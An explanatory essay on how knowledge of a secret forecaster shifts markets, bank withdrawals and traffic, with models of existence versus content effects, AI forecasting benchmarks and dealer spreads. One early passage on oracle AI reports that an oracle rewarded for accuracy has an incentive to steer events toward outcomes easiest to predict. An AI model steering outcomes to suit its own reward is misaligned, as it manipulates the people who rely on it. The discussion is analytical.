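# How the Known Existence of a Secret Forecaster Changes Other Actors' Behavior

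## How could a forecast that nobody else sees change what others do?

A forecast about human affairs can change the events it describes, because people hear it and act on it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up, which makes the forecast self-defeating. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use these two cases to introduce performativity, the influence of a prediction on its own target.

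The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this loop ruled out economic forecasting, because any forecast with enough authority would prompt people to act in ways that changed the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 with a mathematical argument. In its simplest form, forecasts and outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(f) is the outcome that follows once the public has heard the forecast f. A published forecast comes true when R(f) = f. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one such forecast exists. This is because R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so the curve of R must meet the diagonal line where outcome equals forecast.

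Grunberg and Modigliani also separated public predictions from private ones, which, in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, "have no causal powers". For a private forecast, the curve R is flat, meaning the outcome is the same whatever the forecast. That is plainly right when nobody knows the forecast exists, but less obvious when everyone knows it exists and can't see it.

### Three situations

The forecaster is a person, institution or AI system that produces predictions and that others believe is better informed or more accurate than they are. The operator owns the forecaster, reads its forecasts and may act on them. An outsider knows or suspects that the forecaster exists but does not see its forecasts.

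When the operator hides even the forecaster's existence, other people may feel the effects of the operator's actions, such as a price that rises when the operator buys, but they have no reason to connect those effects with a forecast. At the other extreme, the operator publishes everything, and the mathematics of 1954 applies. The puzzle is the case in between, where people know that the forecaster exists but can't see its forecasts.

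Governments regularly produce forecasts that people know about but can't yet see. For example, the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates the size of the country's harvests and releases the figures at a fixed hour. Until then, grain traders know that a figure is coming, but almost nobody knows what it is.

The same situation matters for oracle AI, a system designed only to answer questions, including questions about the future. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise. A predicted fall would come true the same way, because people would sell. Since either forecast would be accurate, accuracy does not determine which one the oracle gives. An oracle rewarded for accuracy also has an incentive to steer events toward whatever is easiest to predict.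 Secrecy is a natural remedy, because nobody can act on a forecast if it stays unread until the outcome is settled. Some proposals for training oracles build on this idea.

There are early signs that the remedy is incomplete. Rubi and Johannes point out that operators who want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again, and that the answers they see can reveal information about the ones they don't see. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, uses a hypothetical startup to illustrate a different problem. Its founder and investors read an oracle's estimate of the chance of success and work or invest accordingly. Announcing either 10% or 90% makes that estimate correct. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance is 40%. Withholding the answer stops the oracle from choosing which estimate becomes correct, but people still respond to getting no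 answer.

### What outsiders can and cannot respond to

Let S stand for everything an outsider observes before acting: the news, the weather, prices, the operator's conduct, the outsider's own plans, and the fact that a forecaster exists. Let F be the secret forecast. The outsider's action A depends on S, and perhaps on some chance element, such as a coin toss, that has nothing to do with F. Now suppose that S is statistically independent of F, so that the outsider is equally likely to observe any given thing whichever forecast is in the drawer. Then A is independent of F as well:

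if P(S | F = f) = P(S) for every f, then P(A | F = f) = P(A) for every f.

However intelligent outsiders are, they cannot act one way when the forecast is good and another way when it is bad, because they have no information about which it is.

Other actors can respond to the forecaster's existence even if they can't see the forecast. Allen (2007), in *Safeguarding America's Agricultural Statistics*, records that in the early 1900s USDA released its cotton reports at noon, and the commodity markets stopped trading for an hour from noon on release days. Traders lost that hour of business because a crop figure existed, whether it was large or small.

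Such a response is an existence effect, which is the part of outsiders' response that stays the same whatever the secret forecast is. The part that varies with the forecast is the content effect. Both are measured against what the same outsiders would have done with the same evidence but no forecaster. An existence effect moves the whole curve R up or down, while a content effect tilts or bends it. R can therefore be flat, as the theory of private prediction requires, and still be higher or lower than it would have been without the forecaster.

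### A market for grain

Suppose drought strikes with probability 30%. A sack of grain is worth 200 after a drought and 100 otherwise. The operator has a forecaster that is always right about the coming season, and the operator keeps each forecast secret. Outsiders know all these facts. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

If nothing they observe is related to the forecast, they price grain at

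0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130.

At a price of 120, a buyer would gain 10 on average, so outsiders would bid the price up. At 140, owners of grain would rush to sell. Knowing that the forecaster is infallible does not help the outsiders. They can infer a 30% chance that it has predicted drought, but that is the same chance they already gave to drought itself. The price is therefore 130 whether or not the hidden forecast is drought.

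Publication would move the price from 130 to either 200 or 100, with a 30% chance of the rise and a 70% chance of the fall. The average change is zero (0.3 × 70 = 0.7 × 30 = 21), so the whole response is a content effect. If the forecast stays sealed, both effects on the price are zero. This assumes that the operator does not trade where anyone can notice, because outsiders who suspect that the person selling to them has read the forecast have a reason to change their terms.

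The outsiders in this market have rational expectations, an idea that economists trace to a 1961 paper by John Muth. This means their expectations are the best predictions possible from the information they have, including information about how others will act. No outsider can improve on the price of 130, even though it is wrong every season because the grain turns out to be worth either 200 or 100.

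Trading at this price is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If everyone else will trade at 130, an outsider who offers 135 overpays and one who offers 125 finds no seller. A game can have more than one equilibrium. In the stock-market example, buying is each investor's best move if all the others buy, and selling is best if all the others sell.

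A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. The infallible grain forecaster is calibrated, but so is a machine that forecasts a 30% chance of drought every spring in a region where drought occurs in 30% of years, and that machine would be useless to anyone who already knew the climate. Outsiders therefore learn little from calibration alone about how much an operator knows that they do not.

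In the strictest sense, a forecaster's existence is "known" when it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that the others know, and so on without end. Two merchants might each hear of the grain forecaster in confidence and believe that the other is ignorant of it and will go on trading at 130. If the operator then announces the forecaster in front of both of them, each learns that the other knows and must now allow for the other's caution. A rumor, a private tip and a public announcement can therefore produce different existence effects even when the machine and the sealed forecast are the same.

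### How the content gets through

The limit on outsiders holds only while nothing they observe is related to the forecast. In practice, that condition fails in four ways.

One way is through shared evidence, since outsiders can look at the same dry fields as the forecaster and guess what it has concluded. The guess may be poor. In January 2026 most people in the corn market expected USDA to trim its estimate of the American crop slightly, according to The Spokesman-Review's *American farmers shun USDA surveys as trust in data erodes*. The department instead raised it by 1.6%, to a record 17.021 billion bushels, and Chicago futures then had their biggest daily fall in years. The traders had misjudged the figure even though they knew that farmers had shifted heavily toward corn.

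The operator's visible actions can also reveal part of the forecast. If the operator fills a warehouse with grain in spring, the neighbors can infer something about the forecast for summer. The cotton scandal of 1905, which Allen recounts, is an extreme case because the action was a deliberate signal. E. S. Holmes Jr., one of three officials who settled USDA's crop figures, had been passing them to Louis Van Riper, a New York cotton trader. When the head of the bureau ordered the three to stay in the work area until the figures were released, Holmes began signaling with a window blind. He set it at the middle of the window if the national figure was close to the level he and Van Riper had estimated beforehand, and moved it if the figure was higher or lower.

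Other people could presumably see the blind too, but only someone who knew the code could use it. An outsider can learn about a forecast from an observation only if the two are related and the outsider knows how. The signal also didn't change when the forecast did. In June 1905, after Holmes had set the blind, a colleague asked for a second look and the officials revised the figure. Van Riper had already traded on the old one. He complained by telegram that the published report was "fraudulent", and exposed the scheme when he explained why he thought so.

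If an operator would have published good news, outsiders can also infer bad news from its silence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI predictor behind a layer of software that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm from answering exceeds the risk from abstaining by more than a set margin. Someone who knows that rule and receives no answer learns something about the prediction. Silence reveals nothing only if the operator would have stayed silent whatever the forecast, as USDA does before its fixed release hour.

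Finally, outsiders can infer a secret forecast when it concerns their own behavior. A general who has decided to attack at dawn, and who believes the enemy has an accurate forecaster, can infer that it has forecast an attack at dawn. The general needs only their own plan to infer this, not a leak, so the enemy can't prevent it by guarding the forecast more closely.

These routes differ in whether the forecast causes the behavior that matches it. Suppose a malfunction had flipped the grain forecast from drought to no drought. An operator who trusted it would have bought less, or spoken where they would have kept quiet, and outsiders watching the operator would have acted differently too. In that case the secret forecast affects what outsiders do, and the old claim about private predictions is false. But the malfunction would not have changed the dry fields or the general's plan, so outsiders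 who reason from those would have acted as they did before. Their behavior matches an accurate forecast, but the forecast did not cause it. The old claim holds for them, though secrecy still does not keep them from acting on what the forecast contains.

USDA has gone to great lengths to close the routes it controls. Bernard watched the procedure for the farming press in 2007 and described it in *Under Lock And Key*. From around midnight until 8:30 in the morning, the statisticians worked in a sealed area with armed guards outside. Wire and lead clasps held the window shades shut in metal tracks, and staff disconnected the telephone and computer lines. If anyone had to leave in an emergency, a guard went with them and stayed until the release. The lockup was still in use in August 2024, according to AgriNews' *Indiana farmer guest of USDA report lockup* (2024). These measures restrict only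 the people who have seen the figure, so a trader can still drive out and look at the corn.

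## Can outsiders work out a secret forecast from what they already know?

A trader who inspects corn fields is trying to guess USDA's figure before its release. The law of iterated expectations, a basic rule of probability, limits such guessing. Suppose a forecaster knows everything an outsider knows and more, and always gives the probability that best fits its information. Then the outsider's best guess of the forecast is the outsider's own probability for the event.

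Let S be everything the outsider observes, G the forecaster's larger body of information, and F = P(drought | G) the secret forecast. According to the law,

E[F | S] = E[P(drought | G) | S] = P(drought | S).

Suppose the risk of drought is 30% and the forecaster's instruments are good but not perfect. In half of all years the forecaster can rule drought out and forecasts 0%. In the other half the forecast is 60%. The forecasts average 30%, which matches the outsider's own estimate. An outsider who thought drought 30% likely but expected the forecast to average 45% would be inconsistent, because expecting a better-informed source to report a higher risk is already a reason to raise one's own estimate. The outsider's best guess of the forecast is therefore 30%, but that guess is wrong every year because the forecast is always either 0% or 60%.

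An outsider who guesses the forecast and acts on the guess is therefore no better off than before. Similar logic underlies the efficient-markets theory of share prices, which Thomas Sargent explains in an article for Econlib, an online economics library. Investors search for any hints about future prices and trade on what they find. Today's price therefore already reflects those hints and is the best available prediction of later prices.

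The law holds only if the forecaster knows what the outsider knows, and calibration alone does not guarantee that. A farmer who has seen the soil crack might put the risk of drought at 50% and still correctly expect a calibrated machine to forecast 30%, because it forecasts 30% every spring. The farmer has no reason to adopt that forecast, which doesn't take the cracked soil into account.

*Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) applies the same reasoning to markets where producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. If an economist's theory predicted that price much better than the producers did, an "insider" could profit by speculating in inventories, running a firm, or selling forecasts to the others. The opportunity disappears once the producers' combined expectation matches the theory. Muth concluded that a public prediction would have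 no substantial effect on the economy unless it was based on inside information. Likewise, outsiders have already acted on whatever part of a secret forecast they can work out for themselves.

Guessing the forecast starts to matter when an outsider finds new evidence, for example by looking at the corn, or expects the operator to act on the forecast.

### Allowing for what the operator will do

The following bank is an illustration with invented numbers. Next week's total withdrawals, in millions, are

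y = s + 0.2f + 0.3m.

Here s is underlying need, the cash that customers want for wages and bills. Everyone knows that it averages 10 million, but only the forecaster knows that it will be 14 million next week. The operator is a large depositor with a correct forecast, f, of total withdrawals. To protect itself, it withdraws 0.2 million for every million in the forecast. The outsiders are the other depositors, who expect total withdrawals of m. They withdraw an extra 0.3 million for every million they expect, because they fear that the bank will run short.

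If no operator acts, outsiders expect withdrawals of m = 10 + 0.3m, which gives m = 14.3. Actual withdrawals are 14 + 0.3 × 14.3 = 18.3.

If an operator acts on the forecast without anyone knowing, outsiders still expect withdrawals of 14.3. The forecast y must be correct after the operator has responded to it, so it must satisfy y = 14 + 0.2y + 0.3 × 14.3, which makes both the forecast and the withdrawals 22.9.

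Now suppose the operator's existence becomes common knowledge while its forecast, f, stays secret. Outsiders know that the operator will withdraw 0.2f. By the law of iterated expectations, their best guess of f is m, the withdrawals they themselves expect. So m = 10 + 0.2m + 0.3m, which gives m = 20. Actual withdrawals rise to (14 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.8 = 25.

The extra 2.1 million comes from an existence effect, and it would be the same in a quiet week. If need were only 6 million, withdrawals would be 12.9 million if nobody knew of the operator and 15 million if everyone did. Outsiders' guess of the forecast still equals their own expectation of withdrawals, as the law requires. But the forecast now helps cause the withdrawals, so outsiders expect more of them once they allow for it.

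A clue raises outsiders' expectation further. Suppose they read about a factory closure and raise their estimate of s from 10 to 12. They now expect 12 / 0.5 = 24, and withdrawals reach 26.5. The news raises their expectation by 4, compared with only 2.9 if there were no operator, because they assume that the operator's forecast reflects the closure too.

The table repeats these results and adds those for a more nervous town, where depositors take out 0.7 million for each million they expect.

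| Situation | Outsiders expect | Withdrawals | Outsiders expect (nervous town) | Withdrawals (nervous town) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator acts | 14.3 | 18.3 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| Operator acts, nobody knows | 14.3 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Everyone knows the operator exists | 20 | 25 | 100 | 105 |
| A clue also raises estimated need to 12 | 24 | 26.5 | 120 | 122.5 |
| Operator publishes the forecast | 28 | 28 | 140 | 140 |

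In the nervous town, learning that the operator exists more than doubles withdrawals, even though the operator behaves no differently for a given forecast. The responses of the operator and other depositors add up to 0.9 there, so outsiders start from a need of 10, add 9 for the responses to that 10, then 8.1 for the responses to the 9, and so on, up to a total of 100. In general they expect 10 / (1 − r), where r is the sum of the responses. That is 20 when r is 0.5 and 1,000 when r is 0.99, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. The effect of a small clue is multiplied by the same factor, 1 / (1 − r).

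These totals assume that people follow the reasoning all the way, but in experiments many people seem to stop after a few steps. Depositors who stopped after three rounds of responses would expect 34 in the nervous town, not 100.

People can also respond in the opposite direction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". His examples are bank runs for trackers and traffic jams for hermits. Suppose y is now the number of cars on a road, in hundreds, and both responses are negative: y = s − 0.2f − 0.3m, with s again at 14. If a forecaster ignored the reaction and announced 14, only 14 − 0.5 × 14 = 7 would come, so the forecast would defeat itself. If the forecaster announced 9.3 instead, the forecast would be correct.

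If nobody knows of the operator or its secret traffic forecast, the operator keeps some of its trucks off the road and traffic falls from 11.7 to 9.7. Once other drivers know of the operator, they expect a clearer road, more of them set out, and traffic rises to 10. Knowledge of a forecaster therefore offsets part of the effect of its action when others respond negatively, as these drivers do, and adds to that effect when they respond positively, as at the bank.

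### Forecasts that stay true after people react

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) describes forecasts that remain correct after people react to them. The 9.3 on the road and the published 28 at the bank are examples. If an operator acts on a secret forecast, the forecast must remain correct after that action, and it must also account for what outsiders know about the operator. Suppose the bank forecast is based on the assumption that the forecaster's existence is still secret, when everyone has found out. The forecast is 22.9 and the operator withdraws accordingly, but the true total is 24.6. The forecast is wrong because people reacted to learning that the forecaster exists, even though no outsider saw the forecast itself.

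Palacio-Vera points out that to find a forecast that stays correct after it is published, a forecaster must know every equation in the system, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct forecast might therefore exist without the forecaster ever finding it. When the forecast stays secret, the forecaster has to work out only one reader's response, but must still estimate what everyone else suspects.

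Economists also disagree about how often such forecasts exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* concludes that accurate prediction is always possible, and can be done efficiently, however the predictions affect events. But it counts forecasts as accurate if a set of statistical tests cannot distinguish them from reality, and forecasts can pass those tests without being exactly right in Jordan's sense.

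### When outsiders know different things

All the outsiders in the bank model share one expectation, m, but real depositors have different expectations. One may have heard about the factory while another has seen a queue outside a branch, and each has to wonder what the others believe.

Townsend (1983) modeled this problem in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*. Firms in separate markets decide how much to invest. Demand in each market is the sum of a lasting part that all the markets share and a temporary local part. A firm that sees its own price rise can't tell which part has changed, so it looks at prices in other markets. Those prices depend on how much other firms have invested, which depends on what those firms forecast, so the firm has to forecast their forecasts to interpret the prices.

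Townsend's firms are rational and keep learning, but their beliefs may never converge. They may respond to noise in one another's decisions even when they have no other economic link. A single shock can also make forecasts and investment swing back and forth, when one would normally expect its effects to fade smoothly.

Later economists have argued about how far this applies. Pearlman and Sargent (2005), in *Knowing the Forecasts of Others*, solved one of Townsend's models and found that the firms all end up with the same forecast of the hidden part of demand, so each firm knows what the others believe. They attribute this to the model having too few sources of randomness for the firms' forecasts to differ. Chahrour and Jurado, in *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, show that prices do not reveal everything in Townsend's original model.

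It is disputed whether people trying to guess a secret forecast can pool their clues just by watching one another. If what they observe contains little noise, each may learn roughly what the whole group knows. With more noise, a bank depositor, for example, may mistake a neighbor's private worry for news about the bank.

### Asking a public AI model instead

Outsiders who can't see the secret forecast can consult a different forecaster. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* reports that the forecasting platform Metaculus now has a tool, Autocast, that will forecast almost any question a user asks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a similar system from the start-up FutureSearch. When asked for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, the system searched the web and answered 7% in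 five minutes.

In the earlier grain market example, drought has a 30% chance and the secret forecaster is infallible. Suppose a public model is right 80% of the time in both drought and non-drought years, and this spring it predicts drought. It predicts drought correctly in 24% of all years (0.3 × 0.8) and wrongly in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The chance that the secret forecast is also drought is therefore 24 / 38, or 63%, so outsiders should now pay 163 for a sack of grain, up from 130. To be 90% sure that the secret forecast is drought, they would need a public model that is right a little over 95% of the time.

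Outsiders learn about the secret forecast only by learning about the weather it predicts. If the model uses only public evidence, a perfectly rational outsider would already have drawn the same conclusions and would learn nothing from it. Real people can't read everything, so a public model can bring them closer to that ideal.

Public models are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute on its ForecastBench test, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters. (The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.) The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by the developers of one specialized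 system, already claimed results on ForecastBench statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but acknowledged that the test was relatively easy.

By July 2026 several systems had reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim for this reason. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

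Tournaments with live human opponents avoid this problem, and their results support the same conclusion. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported.

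A public model may also be repeating what outsiders can already see. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of the tested forecasters did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. Some bettors have reportedly made large profits with AI guidance, including one developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but winners are more likely than losers to publicize their results. An outsider who has already looked at the market price may gain little from also asking a model.

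An operator whose only advantage is a better model may not keep it for long. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by roughly four months on general benchmarks. The gap was much wider in First Proof's own test, where the open-weight system made major errors in every solution it submitted and reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of ten months earlier.

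Mathematics may be a poor guide to forecasting. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trained an open-weight model specifically to forecast, and it scored within a few points of leading commercial models on 113 questions from 2025. Most of the researchers' evidence therefore suggests that public models lag by months, not years. Even a few months' lag is enough to protect a forecast of this summer's harvest, because the harvest will be in before the public model catches up.

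### Models that make the same mistakes

This section has so far assumed that the secret forecaster is never wrong. If it is a fallible AI model, an outsider may be able to predict its mistakes. Suppose the secret model, like the public one, is right 80% of the time. If the two models are copies of each other, an outsider who sees the public model predict drought can be certain that the secret model does too, although drought follows only 63% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the secret model also predicts drought is just 58%. Shared errors make the secret forecast easier to guess, but they don't help the outsider predict drought.

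Shared errors also reduce the benefit of asking several models. Suppose the chance of drought is 30% before any forecast, and two models that are each right 80% of the time both predict drought. The chance rises to 87% if their errors are independent, but only to 63% if the models are copies, the same as with one model.

Forecasts from actual models are not close to independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure exaggerates the similarity, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Aitchison and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing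 the forecasts directly. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 still gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and the specially trained open-weight model differed more from the rest.

Studies outside forecasting suggest that models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement among several models therefore gives an outsider less evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources would.

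How closely a public model can match a secret one's forecasts probably depends on how the operator built the secret one. Among models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found error correlations often above 0.95 within families of similar models, but weak or even negative correlations between families. A secret forecaster may be easy to imitate if its operator added instructions to a commercial chatbot, but will be much harder to imitate if the operator trained a different kind of model on different material. Outsiders may not know which approach the operator took.

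Widely used public models could also lead many people to make the same mistake. Muth's theory allows for individual mistakes because they largely cancel out, but he warned that it would need changing if the mistakes were strongly correlated. Suppose a popular model leads all the bank's depositors to believe that need is 12 when it is really 10. They expect withdrawals of 24 instead of 20, and actual withdrawals rise from 20 to 21.5. Spiro looked for signs that AI models had influenced human forecasts on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found no significant effect, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

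### What private data keeps hidden

Outsiders can't make up for missing data by building better models. A secret forecast that obeys the law of iterated expectations equals the probability that public evidence supports, plus a correction for what only the forecaster knows. Given the public evidence, that correction averages zero. Outsiders with a perfect public model could work out the public probability but not this year's correction, though they might know which direction is more likely. In the grain market, the infallible forecast is below the public 30% in seven years out of ten, but the rarer upward corrections are larger, so the average is still zero.

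In the bank model, outsiders who know of the operator expect 20 when the secret forecast is 25. The gap arises entirely because they believe need is 10 when it is 14. A public model that detected the factory closure would narrow the gap to 2.5. To eliminate the rest, outsiders would need something like the customers' account records.

Some private data is for sale. The Hindustan Times reported that the start-up Mantic gives its forecasting system specialized, paywalled datasets that ordinary public models can't easily reach. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of another start-up, Preseen, said hedge funds were the quickest to buy AI forecasts. A rival fund might be able to buy the same data and rebuild much of a competitor's forecast, but a household with a free chatbot could not.

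No one can buy farmers' confidential answers to USDA before the release, and an operator's own plans are usually just as private. A correct forecast has to allow for those plans, so outsiders who can't see them must ask conditional questions, such as how much money would leave the bank if its largest depositor withdrew. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. Experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

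## How do markets respond when someone is suspected of knowing the outcome?

People who can't rebuild a private forecast can still protect themselves from its owner. In the grain market, outsiders kept trading at 130 a sack because the operator never traded where anyone could notice. If they suspect that the operator is among their customers, they can no longer safely sell at 130, because the operator will pay that price only when the forecast is drought and the sack is worth 200. Economists call this adverse selection, the loss from dealing with someone who has better information and trades only when they expect to profit from it. The operator is an informed trader, someone who knows more than the market about what an asset will be worth.

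### What a suspected insider costs everyone else

Dealers, or market makers, make money by trading with whoever turns up. A dealer posts an ask, the price at which it will sell, and a lower bid, the price at which it will buy. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 that a spread can arise even if dealers have no costs and make no profit, purely because the next customer might be informed.

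Suppose a grain dealer believes that 20 of every 100 customers are agents of the operator, who buy a sack if the forecast is drought and sell one if it isn't. The other 80 are bakers and farmers who don't know the forecast and are equally likely to buy or sell. In a drought year, 60 of the 100 customers will buy, compared with 40 in other years. An order to buy therefore raises the dealer's probability of drought from 30% to 39%, and an order to sell lowers it to 22%. To break even, the dealer has to ask 139 and bid 122.

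At those prices the dealer gains 9 on each sack it sells to a baker and loses 61 on each sack it sells to an agent. Every 100 customers include, on average, 40 ordinary buyers and 6 agents buying ahead of a drought, so the gains and losses cancel. The spread of 17 is an existence effect, because the dealer posts the same two prices whatever the forecast is. The bakers and farmers pay for the spread. If half the customers were agents, the dealer would have to ask 156 and bid 112.5.

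This dealer knows that the agents exist and how common they are. In *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation*, Çetin and Lin (2026) studied dealers who are unsure whether there is an insider. In their simplest example, an asset is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Dealers believe with probability p that there is one insider, who knows the asset's value. Everyone else is a noise trader, whose orders are unrelated to that value. The dealers commit to their prices first and learn only the total of all the orders.

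An insider who knows that the asset is worth +1 will buy at any price below 1, and one who knows that it is worth −1 will sell at any price above −1. Now suppose the total comes out as a purchase. With probability p an insider is behind it and the asset is worth 1. With probability 1 − p only noise traders are behind it, and the asset is worth 0 on average. The fair price for the first unit is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

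By the same reasoning, dealers bid −p, so the spread is 2p. If they think there is a 20% chance of an insider, they ask 0.2 and bid −0.2 before anyone has traded.

Larger orders cost more per unit because noise traders rarely place them. Suppose the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 units, so it is typically about that far from zero. If p is 20%, the 1,000th unit costs 0.44 and the 2,000th costs 0.85.

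An insider profits more if dealers doubt that it exists. If dealers are certain it exists, they charge 1 for any purchase, so the insider gains nothing by buying from them and can profit only by buying what noise traders happen to be selling. If dealers have doubts, the insider can also buy from them for less than 1. The table applies Çetin and Lin's formulas to noise orders of this size. The last column is p times the insider's profit. Because dealers break even on average, this is also what noise traders lose on average if p is correct.

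| Dealers' probability of an insider | Spread | Insider's average profit if it exists | Average cost to noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 800 | 800 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,040 | 520 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1,390 | 280 |

An operator that trades on its forecasts loses money when the forecaster becomes widely known, even if no forecast leaks. Noise traders lose too. Dealers set the spread according to what they believe, so a false rumor of a forecaster widens it just as much as a true one. When the rumor is false, nobody is trading on inside information, but noise traders still pay the wider spread and dealers keep the money.

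Dealers may also be unsure how many insiders there are. In Çetin and Lin's numerical experiments, prices rose less steeply with order size when the number of insiders was more uncertain, even though the average number, given that there was at least one, stayed the same. The expected number of insiders is therefore not enough to predict how much a large order will move the price.

The owner of a forecaster might also be a competing dealer, who doesn't trade against the other dealers' quotes. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) simulated markets in which two to four dealers learned to set prices by trial and error. One dealer received a private signal about where the market was heading, and the signal's accuracy ranged from useless to perfect. In every version of the simulation, the uninformed dealers' spreads stayed about the same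 or narrowed. They had a reason to widen them, because a better-informed rival avoids loss-making customers and leaves more of them to everyone else. But the informed dealer also offered better prices, so a competitor that widened its spread would have lost more from missed business than it saved.

The uninformed dealers gained more by inferring part of their rival's secret from its quotes than by widening their spreads to protect themselves. When the rival was perfectly informed, a dealer with fixed quotes earned 24.2 units less than one using the strategy learned in the simulation. Widening its spread reduced the shortfall to 18.2, while adjusting its quotes in the same direction as the rival's reduced it to 4.5. The result doesn't carry over to a market where the forecaster's owner is a customer, like the grain operator's agents, because the total amount of loss-making business in this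 simulation is the same however much any dealer knows.

### Why anyone still trades

Strong enough suspicion can stop trade altogether. Suppose the bakers and farmers have all the grain they want, and the operator offers a merchant 150 for a sack. The merchant thinks the sack is worth 130 but refuses, knowing that the operator would offer 150 only if it had forecast drought. An offer of 190 fails for the same reason. The merchant would accept 200, but at that price the operator gains nothing.

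Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982, known as the no-trade theorem. It assumes that people have already made every trade that benefits both sides, that they started from the same probabilities, and that their rationality is common knowledge. Under these conditions, private information that some of them receive later gives them no reason to trade. A trade would require both sides to expect a gain, each knowing that the other does too, even though one side's gain is the other's loss when only the grain's value is at stake.

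Trade continues because these assumptions fail. Bakers need grain whatever the operator knows, and some speculators overestimate their own skill. Dealers can recover from these customers what they lose to informed ones, as long as enough of them keep trading. If half the customers are agents and the ask is 156, a baker who can't afford more than 150 leaves the market. The agents are then a larger share of those who remain, so dealers have to raise the ask again, and more bakers leave. If all the bakers leave, the only grain for sale costs 200.

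In 1980, however, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified a limit on how much private information prices can reveal. Suppose the grain price jumped to 200 the moment the forecaster predicted drought. The operator would earn nothing from the forecast, and if the forecaster cost money to run, the operator would shut it down. The price would then return to 130, which would make a forecaster worth running again. The market can settle only if the price reveals part of the forecast but leaves enough hidden for the operator to cover the cost of producing it. This limit applies if the operator runs the forecaster for trading profits. A government that runs one to protect its food supply doesn't need those profits, so it could keep the forecaster running even if prices revealed the whole forecast.

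The operator also has some control over how much its trades reveal. *Strategic Informed Trading and the Value of Private Information* (Anthropelos and Robertson, 2025) models a large investor whom everyone knows to be informed. When she takes into account how her orders affect the price, she trades so that the price reveals less of what she knows than if she ignored that effect. Uninformed traders anticipate this and respond less to the price. In this model, more accurate information always benefits her. In Grossman and Stiglitz's setting, where informed traders ignore their effect on the price, more accurate information can leave them worse off, presumably because the price reveals more of what they know.

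### What the operator's orders reveal

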